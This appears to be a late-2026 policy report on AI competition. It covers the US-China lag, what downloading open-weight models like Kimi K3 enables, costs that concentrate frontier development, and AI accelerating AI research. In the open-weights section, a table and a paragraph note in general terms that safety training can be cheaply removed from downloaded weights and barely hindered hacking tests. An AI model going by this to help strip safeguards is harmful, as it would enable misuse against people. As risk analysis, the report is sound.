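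The gap looks smaller when measured in months. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, scores 50 on version 5, so MiniMax-M4 was at least three months behind when it came out in December. The lag is longer if an older model also reached 47. Release timing may also explain part of the recent widening. Several American models came out in November, while 有机大橘子 has heard that most other Chinese developers postponed their next releases to January.

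Forecasts that the gap will widen further are based mainly on compute. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. 虎嗅网 adds that American developers increasingly use their own models for research, so a lead in capability could speed up the next improvement.

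The case that the gap is narrowing relies on the trend up to the summer. Extending that trend, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. The autumn results already count against the 2027 projection. MiniMax promises that its next model will move closer to Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT之家, but does not promise to match it.

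scaling01 also made a forecast that bears more directly on a halt by the leaders. The usual lag looks backward, but for a halt, what matters is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. Measured backward, Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in March 2027, or 11 months after its release. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. The forward gap is longer because the American frontier had moved so far ahead with Mythos Preview, and a halt at that level would have bought about nine to eleven months instead of five.

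## Do open-weight releases multiply the number of actors that matter?

Releasing a near-frontier model's weights can raise the number of actors able to use or modify it from a few to thousands, but it adds very few who can build a better one. In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests and four to seven months behind in hacking. A release therefore matters most for dangers that require only a capable model, and much less for those that also require a large number of chips.

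### What a download allows

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, eleven days after it began selling access to the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. The table lists rough requirements for five things people might do with the weights.

| Activity | Hardware | Cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | 8 Nvidia B300 or 16 H200 chips | $500–1,700 a day for the H200s | an experienced server engineer |
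| Remove its safeguards | about the same, or more if it takes retraining | little beyond the cost of running it | some experience of training models |
| Fine-tune all of it | at least three 8-chip B300 servers | not public | a specialist team or a hosted service |
| Build a much stronger specialist model on it | thousands of chips | probably tens of millions of dollars | a research team |
| Train a successor | at least 3,000–6,000 H100s for three months | $10–20 million for one run of K3's size, and far more in total | a full AI lab |

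Many medium-sized companies could run K3. A user who posted a report on Moonshot AI's download page got it working on 16 H200s in two servers. The first program the user tried had a memory bug and the second needed two fixes, after which the model started in 13 minutes. At the contract prices reported earlier, $1.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, the chips would cost $21 to $72 an hour, counting each H200 as one H100e. They produced up to 147 tokens a second, and at that speed a million tokens would cost $39 to $136.

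Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. On the day of the release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most at the same price. A small private copy is therefore an expensive way to do ordinary work. Larger installations are more efficient, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 chips. The main reasons to run a small private copy are to keep data private and to avoid a provider's rules.

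Those rules provide most of a closed model's protection against misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer cannot monitor users who have their own copies of a model, filter their requests or ban them. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, safeguards hardly interfered.

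Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples or tasks, needs much more memory than running it. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, fine-tuned all of K3's parameters. A saved copy of the training state took up 28 terabytes (10 bytes per parameter), which is 18 times the size of the download. The working weights alone need 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 21 B300 chips. The company completed 50 training steps on a hard coding task within a day, and it now sells this kind of fine-tuning as a service.

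Other services have made fine-tuning smaller models cheap and simple. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *Tinker* charged $0.40 per million training tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*), so training on 10 million tokens cost $4. Anyone can also use Tinker to fine-tune the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. But customers of such services again depend on a company that can refuse the job.

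Building a much better model on an open one takes far more work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Epoch AI estimates K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That amount alone would exceed the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

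Further training can add a lot of capability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 is the model that could build complete attacks on its own. This is the best argument that someone who downloads a model could become a dangerous developer without paying for pretraining. However, the lab that made the improvement had also built the base model, and it used its own data, methods and staff.

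### Why is a successor harder to build?

Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train K3, according to NVIDIA's page for the model, so its training compute is uncertain. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used one to two times as many for K3, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI converts compute into money with this formula:

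cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One such run costs $10–20 million, assuming H100s cost $1.50 an hour and run at 40% of their peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Experiments would at least double that cost if they took more compute than the final runs, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. A true successor would also have to be better than K3, which probably means a larger run.

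The download leaves out the training data and most of the practical knowledge gained from failed experiments. Moonshot did publish a technical report and three of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). One tool manages the isolated virtual computers in which the model practices tasks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million of these computers. Another lab can copy the software, but it still has to pay for practice on that scale and invent suitable tasks.

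K3 can also do some of the development work. Moonshot says an early version handled most of its team's optimization of kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. A small lab that downloads K3 gets this help too, but the lab still starts several months behind the frontier and has to catch up before it can advance it. K3's release therefore gave a useful start to perhaps dozens of companies that can already afford large training runs, but the release alone did not make any of them a frontier developer.

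### How soon do open models catch up?

How far open models lag behind the frontier determines how long a new capability stays with the few developers that reached it first. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives several estimates of this lag, and AISI has separately estimated the lag in hacking capabilities.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
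| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 models | hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |

The general lag has been fairly stable, and the difference in ECI scores rose only from 7 points to 8. Tech Jacks Solutions gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the 8-point figure, so the increase may be noise. The lag is longer on private tests, at eight to ten months.

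The hacking results are harder to reconcile. The low end of AISI's summer range comes from short tasks. The high end comes from longer simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

Epoch AI's later estimate, a lag of six to seven months, is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August. That puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 had already matched closed models from about the same time. Open models may have made little progress on broad hacking tests over the summer, or the two sets of tests may differ. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. For now, six months is a reasonable planning figure for the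 lag in hacking, give or take a few months.

Getting a capability onto an ordinary computer takes longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch lists no newer estimate, and the largest open models have since become far too big for such hardware. K3's weights would fill about 50 high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. If the 2025 finding still holds, it is because smaller models keep improving.

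### Counting the actors for a particular danger

A single count of actors is not very useful, since different dangers need different resources. A better measure is the effective number of actors for a given capability C, number of chips K and date t:

N(C, K, t) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that, at that date, actor i has the skill and hardware to run a model of at least capability C on K H100e without anyone's permission. The number measures ability, not intent. Unlike the effective number based on the concentration index, it gives a small company the same weight as a large one if both can do the harm.

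The first case is a danger that needs only one copy of a model as capable as K3, such as an automated attack on a small, poorly defended network. K is 16 in this case. The day before the release, three developers had a model at that level on the ECI: OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. Soon afterwards, at least ten organizations had one, including at least six other hosting companies and Applied Compute.

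The true number was probably much higher. At the end of 2025, about 9.9 million H100e were running outside the five largest American developers, enough for roughly 620,000 copies of K3. If 1% of that compute belonged to separate actors with 16 chips each and the skill to run K3, there would be about 6,200 such actors. The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores differences in memory between chips. But even 620 actors would be too many to correct one by one.

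The second danger needs the same model and 100,000 H100e. At the H200 user's rates, that many chips could run about 6,250 copies of K3 and answer about 340,000 requests at once, enough for a very large workforce of AI agents. Before the release, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly had both the model and the chips. Moonshot had the model, but according to Interconnected, a shortage of compute forced Moonshot to pause new sign-ups.

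After the release, the count was about nine. The other seven were Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and ByteDance, which probably all had enough chips. Even if all the compute outside the five developers had been split equally, no more than about 100 actors could each have had a fleet that size.

| | One copy of K3 (16 H100e) | A large fleet (100,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the release | 3 | 2 |
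| After the release | at least 10, probably thousands | about 9 |
| Upper limit from the number of chips | about 620,000 | about 100 |

The increase from two to nine overstates the effect, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had models of their own within about two ECI points of K3 by August. It may still be practical to watch every actor for the second danger, but for the first, the number of actors is manageable only until somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. At the lags measured so far, that would happen about four to seven months after the first closed model reaches that level. Within roughly a year, the actors may include anyone with a good gaming computer.

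### Have attackers used open models?

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

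In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Low prices help explain their appeal. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

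Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites reporting that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria planned attacks using mostly closed AI. The resold access in the British report is another example. But the provider of a closed model can at least look for customers who misuse it and cut them off.

Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

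This evidence supports the claim that open models have made attacks cheaper and more common, but it does not yet show that they have let weak groups do the kind of damage that only the best hackers could do before. It also does not measure what share of attacks depends on open weights.

### How many organizations decide on releases?

Very few open-weight releases multiply the number of actors that matter. In 2026 the strongest open models came from a handful of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and one company's decision to release a model can make a large difference. Moonshot's K3 scored 5.3 ECI points higher than GLM-5.2, the best open model of June, which is about four and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, thousands of potential users would have had to wait for another company to release an open model as good.

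Companies also change their policies. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but a year later offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba has long released the weights of only some of its models. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, as it did with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, but released the weights of smaller models such as Qwen3-235B. OpenAI and Google have released small open models and kept their best ones closed.

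The reasons are largely commercial. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so few users that the company opened the later ones. Releasing the weights brought publicity and let other companies serve customers that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve. Moonshot is now trying to recover some of the revenue through K3's license. Any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

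This gives Moonshot some control over large hosting companies. It also gives governments a contract to block, which would be easier than banning downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information that the government cannot prohibit. Neither the license nor a ban on such contracts would do much to stop a criminal with a private copy.

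There is therefore a good case for treating the few releasing companies as the real source of the problem, but only before a release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Nvidia published its own modified version of K3 on August 14, 18 days after Moonshot's release (NVIDIA, 2026). If Moonshot had deleted its files on August 14, the copies held by Nvidia and everyone else would have kept working.

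A small number of deciders also gives less protection than it seems to, because one release is enough. If n developers have equally capable models and each releases its weights with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of releasing their model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 83%. To keep that chance below 10%, each developer's probability would have to be about 2%. Persuading four of the five not to release would not help much if the fifth wanted the publicity of a release.

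A government can act on several developers at once, and China has begun to consider it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

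The draft leaves open how strictly Beijing would treat a future model like K3. Simplified licensing could be a formality, or it could give one government a veto over most of the world's best open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web.

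Even a strict Chinese rule would affect only later releases. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3, GLM-5.3 and existing copies of them would remain available.

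## What keeps the number of frontier developers small?

Competing for the top position now costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and very few organizations can raise that much. A single record-size training run costs far less, at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the main barrier is paying for frontier research year after year. The leading companies can do this most easily because good models attract customers and investors. AI that speeds up its developer's research may become another barrier, but by late 2026 it had not kept Google from catching up.

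### The cost of training and research

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. This is consistent with its other figures, since training compute has grown fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold, which implies that the cost should grow about 3.4-fold.

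The largest publicly known runs have fallen behind both trends. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. It would have risen 18-fold if it had grown 2.4-fold a year, and 65-fold if it had grown 3.5-fold a year. Grok 4 alone would account for about a tenfold increase, since it used 25 times GPT-4's compute on chips that were roughly 2.5 times cheaper per operation. The known record has therefore hardly moved since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Either developers stopped making final runs more expensive or they stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to tell.

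The final training run accounts for less than half of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Most of the money went to other work, such as small-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size.

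OpenAI's whole research program costs far more than a final training run. If the company spends half of its planned $50 billion for 2026 on research, the same share as in 2025, the $25 billion would cover dozens of final runs at several hundred million dollars each. A company that can afford one such run is therefore still far from able to compete with OpenAI. It would also have to keep spending, since recent leads have lasted only about three months.

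Most governments cannot pay this much either. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that small and middle powers can realistically run and adapt models under their own control, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems.

Money alone is not enough to reach the frontier. xAI paid for the largest known training run and Meta's lab had about a million H100 equivalents, yet in August both were around six months behind the frontier. Moonshot was closer with far less compute. Know-how must therefore be a separate barrier, although a company can acquire some of it by hiring, which is why Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages in 2025.

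### Why high fixed costs favor a few companies

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the costs of AI push the market toward a few companies. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer pays the same to train a model whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Serving one more user costs little by comparison. The developer with the most users therefore has the lowest average cost and can charge less than its rivals or spend more on research.

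Economies of scope add to this advantage. The same model can write software, summarize contracts and tutor students, so its developer can spread the training cost over many markets. A company that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from lawyers. Korinek and Vipra describe concentration as a tendency and a future risk, and competition between the leading developers as fierce.

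In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research and roughly $8 billion on serving users. The table uses these figures for a rough estimate of how strong the effect is, comparing OpenAI with hypothetical rivals that do the same research but have more or fewer users.

| Users compared with OpenAI | Research compute | Serving compute | Cost per user compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | $8 billion | $4 billion | 150% |
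| the same | $8 billion | $8 billion | 100% |
| double | $8 billion | $16 billion | 75% |

This is an advantage, but a much weaker one than in ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. It also shrinks if serving users takes a growing share of compute, as it did at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025.

The number of developers that a market can support depends on its size:

n = m × R / F

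R is the market's yearly revenue, m is the share left after the cost of serving users, and F is what one developer must spend on research each year to stay at the frontier. If F is $25 billion and m is one half, each developer needs $50 billion of yearly revenue, so a $200 billion market can support four developers. The values of m and R are illustrative. The formula also doesn't apply to every company in the short run, because Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising profits, and investors can cover losses for years.

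Recent growth should have made room for more developers, because n rises when R grows faster than F. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's compute budget grew only about threefold in 2026.

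But developers choose F themselves. When revenue rises, the leaders can spend the extra money on a better model, and anyone who wants to match it has to spend more too. Economists call such expenses endogenous sunk costs. They can keep a market concentrated however large it gets, if customers will pay a lot more for the best product than for the next best. This seems true of difficult programming and research, where a slightly better model can finish a job that another one fails. It is much less true of routine work, and the heavy use of cheap Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that many customers are happy with a model that is a few months old.

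The argument for a few companies also assumes that rivals cannot cheaply copy the results of expensive research, but the success of followers in 2026 gives good reason to doubt this. Customers can also switch suppliers easily, and many have a reason to keep two. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 went further, claiming that the leading developers had "no moat", or lasting protection from competitors. The memo was right that leaders can lose their position quickly, but less accurate about newcomers, since the three highest-ranked developers of late 2026 were all established by 2023. High fixed costs are a good explanation for why only a few companies are at the top, but not for one company winning everything, which is consistent with *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*.

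### Revenue, data and capital

A good model brings in revenue, which pays for compute that helps build the next model. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its compute spending roughly doubled between the first and second quarters.

The same spending makes it harder for other developers to reach the frontier. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A small developer with a fixed budget could then rent nearly a quarter less compute.

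This growth cannot continue at the same rate for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it, world investment in AI hardware would have to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Revenue may fall short even sooner. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth had slowed and it was making an operating loss again.

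User data is a weaker source of advantage. Users' requests show a developer where its model fails and what work people want done, and the developer can turn some requests into training tasks. If user data mattered most, OpenAI, with around a billion users, should be well ahead of Anthropic, and Meta should not have been six months behind. Data that developers make or buy may matter more. Epoch AI suggests that better data could account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. It also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods that work better at larger scale. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would get less from such a method even if it knew every detail.

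Capital markets can supply money before the revenue arrives. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is nearly three times what Anthropic was on course to spend on compute that year. But $70.7 billion in compute commitments falls due in the twelve months after September, so even a record offering covers little more than a year of such commitments.

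MiniMax and Z.ai also sold shares to the public in 2026, but no other developer has raised money on Anthropic's scale this way. The realistic alternative is to have a parent company with very large profits, such as Alphabet or Meta. Dependence on investors also makes the lead fragile. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most commercial frontier labs have more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. If lenders lost confidence, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in more trouble than Google.

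### AI that speeds up its developer's research

In the other feedback loop, a developer uses its best model internally to write code, run experiments and analyze results, so it builds the next model sooner.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and another rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and no task reached full autonomy.

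The 26% is rough because Claude rated its own contribution, but an increase from under 1% in six months is too large to be only a rating error if the method stayed the same. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the tasks, it could speed up overall progress very little if people do the slowest parts.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed-up more directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the models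 improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest Anthropic believes it knows things its rivals do not.

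Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up individual researchers by much more than twofold. Capability comes from training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute does not accelerate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, a threefold speed-up needs nine times (3²) as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's best guess is a tenfold increase in effective labor, close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic staff informally report.

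Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption of fixed compute. METR ruled out growth in compute for training, but a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for experiments too. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute is fixed, but only twice as much of both labor and compute if both grow. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half when both grow. That share may understate AI's contribution, since the extra compute might not have been worth buying without the AI. Still, the more the speed-up depends on compute for experiments, the less a rival with few chips would gain from having an equally good AI researcher.

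### Would faster research widen the lead?

A company that speeds up first does not necessarily increase its lead, measured in time. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and the leader doubles its pace. The table shows the follower's lag under four assumptions about the follower's pace.

| Follower's pace | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 9 months | 15 months |
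| 1.5 times as fast from the start | 6 months | 9 months |
| twice as fast once it reaches the level where the leader sped up | 6 months | 6 months |
| twice as fast from the start | 3 months | 3 months |

The third row is the natural starting assumption, because the follower gets an equally capable AI researcher six months later. Its lag stays at six months, but those months now contain twice as much progress, so the capability gap doubles. The gap between American and Chinese models in the autumn of 2026 may be an early example, since it widened in index points but perhaps not in months.

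The lag itself grows only if the leader gets more out of AI at a given level than the follower later does. More research compute would give the leader this advantage, as would methods of organizing AI agents that stay secret. The Rundown AI notes that rivals need workflows, money for repeated runs and human oversight as well as a capable model. Keeping the best model in-house also helps the leader, since rivals cannot rent it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised METR's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

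So far the leaders have not shut out well-funded rivals. Google went from seventh to a tie for first on the Artificial Analysis index in about two months, while METR found Anthropic progressing at double speed. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks. Both explanations concern measurement rather than Anthropic pulling away from other developers.

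A shortage of compute for experiments could eventually limit the speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a model in which even unlimited AI labor would raise the pace of software progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed. With equal weights on labor and compute, the formula is

pace = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5

where L is the amount of research labor relative to today. Ten times the labor gives 2.8 times the pace, and a hundred times gives six. The ceiling is thus too high to stop a leader from pulling away, but the diminishing returns begin early and leave followers more time to catch up. For the next year, METR found no obvious bottleneck, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

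Safety measures can also slow the leaders. OpenAI said in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the AI work it monitored, and that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. A coordinated slowdown would have a larger effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to such a slowdown.

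## How do followers catch up with the leaders?

Followers catch up mainly because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore reach today's frontier in about 12 to 15 months, or sooner if it can train on the leader's outputs. The leader benefits from the same savings, so a follower can keep reaching the leader's old level without ever overtaking the leader.

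### Why a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce

Chips do more arithmetic per dollar every year, and developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photos with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

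The reduction in operations comes from better algorithms and better training data, and it follows roughly this formula:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed to reach a capability today, C(t) is the compute needed after t months, and h is the halving time. A developer that has only a fraction f of C₀ must wait

t = h × log₂(1/f)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait 3.32 halving times, because log₂(10) is 3.32. The formula assumes that the developer keeps the same amount of compute and learns of every improvement immediately.

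*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it halves every 4.6 months, and the wait for a tenfold drop is about 15 months. Anson Ho, a co-author, later wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess, which also counts post-training, was tenfold a year. That shortens the halving time to 3.6 months and the wait to 12 months.

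Both figures are very uncertain. The paper measured how much capability three families of Meta's Llama models gained from extra compute, and attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better software. The estimated software improvement ranged from none to 50-fold a year, depending on the family. Ho's 80% range is twofold to 50-fold, so the wait could be from seven to 40 months.

Followers may be able to move faster than these averages. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes progress that advances the frontier from progress that reduces the compute needed to repeat an old result. For several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the post tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each score. That minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. Repeating a result is easier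 partly because followers know it is possible, and partly because they can use existing models to produce training data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time (months) | Wait with a tenth of the compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 | 12 |
| LessWrong post, median | 16-fold | 3.0 | 10 |
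| LessWrong post, weighted average | 57-fold | 2.1 | 7 |

The LessWrong figures are probably too high. Results for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. One commenter noted that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an older, much slower estimate, a halving time of 8.4 months, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate the wait would be 28 months.

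Followers may also gain less than the averages suggest, because some methods save more compute at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that replacing an older type of network with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These training runs were tiny, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at the frontier.

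Individual models can deviate widely from the formula. Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, a gap that should have taken Moonshot 25 to 32 months to close under the formula, but Moonshot came close in four. Ho thinks one reason is that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which made it much easier to catch than an efficient model trained with the same compute.

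### Why the leader can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues argue that rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability because doing so costs less. The performance effect lets every actor, including the leader, get more capability from the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made this distinction earlier for savings in training data.

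Suppose a capability needs 100 units of compute today and the requirement falls tenfold each year. The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match what each developer can do with a fixed budget.

| Developer | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Follower with a tenth of the compute | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small lab with a hundredth | 1 | 10 | 100 |

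The follower reaches the capability after a year and the small lab after two. But the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower and reaches every new capability first. A dangerous capability would therefore spread from one developer to three, even though the order of the developers stays the same.

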